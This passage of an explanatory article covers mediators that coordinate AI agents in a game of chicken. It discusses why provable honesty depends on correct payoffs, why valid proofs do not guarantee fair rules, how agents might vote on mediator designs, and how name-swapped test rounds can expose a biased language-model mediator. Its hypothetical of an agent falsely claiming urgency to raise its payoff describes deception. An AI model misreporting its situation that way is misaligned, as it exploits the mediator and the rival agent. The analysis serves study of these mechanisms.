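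This works only if the mediator has the payoffs right. Suppose an agent with no urgent delivery actually gets 6.5 by daring while its rival yields. By claiming to be urgent and then following the advice, it would average about 6.33 instead of 6. A mediator can prove that agents do best by being honest under the payoffs in its rule, but not that these are the agents' real payoffs.

A valid proof doesn't make the rule fair either. A mediator could announce a rule that agent 1 always dares and agent 2 always yields when both deliveries are urgent. Neither agent would gain by disobeying, and every proof would pass. A verifiable count likewise can't show that the voting method or the district boundaries were fair. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that enforcing a contract can't correct wrong terms.

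The parties therefore have to choose the rule before the mediator commits to it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents propose designs for a mediator and choose among them by approval voting. Each design specifies what the mediator does if both traders hand a trade over to it and if only one does. A vote gives the parties a say, but a majority could choose a design that works badly for everyone else, and two agents with opposite interests would tie.

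Two agents can see whom a table of twelve cases favours by reading it, but they can't check a language model that way. A biased model would favour the same side each time while every attestation passed. Test rounds can expose some of this bias. The agents can submit the same pair of made-up reports many times, exchanging their names in half of the rounds. If agent 1 is still told "dare" more often than agent 2, the model is treating them differently because of who they are. Other kinds of bias would need other tests, which someone would first have to think of.
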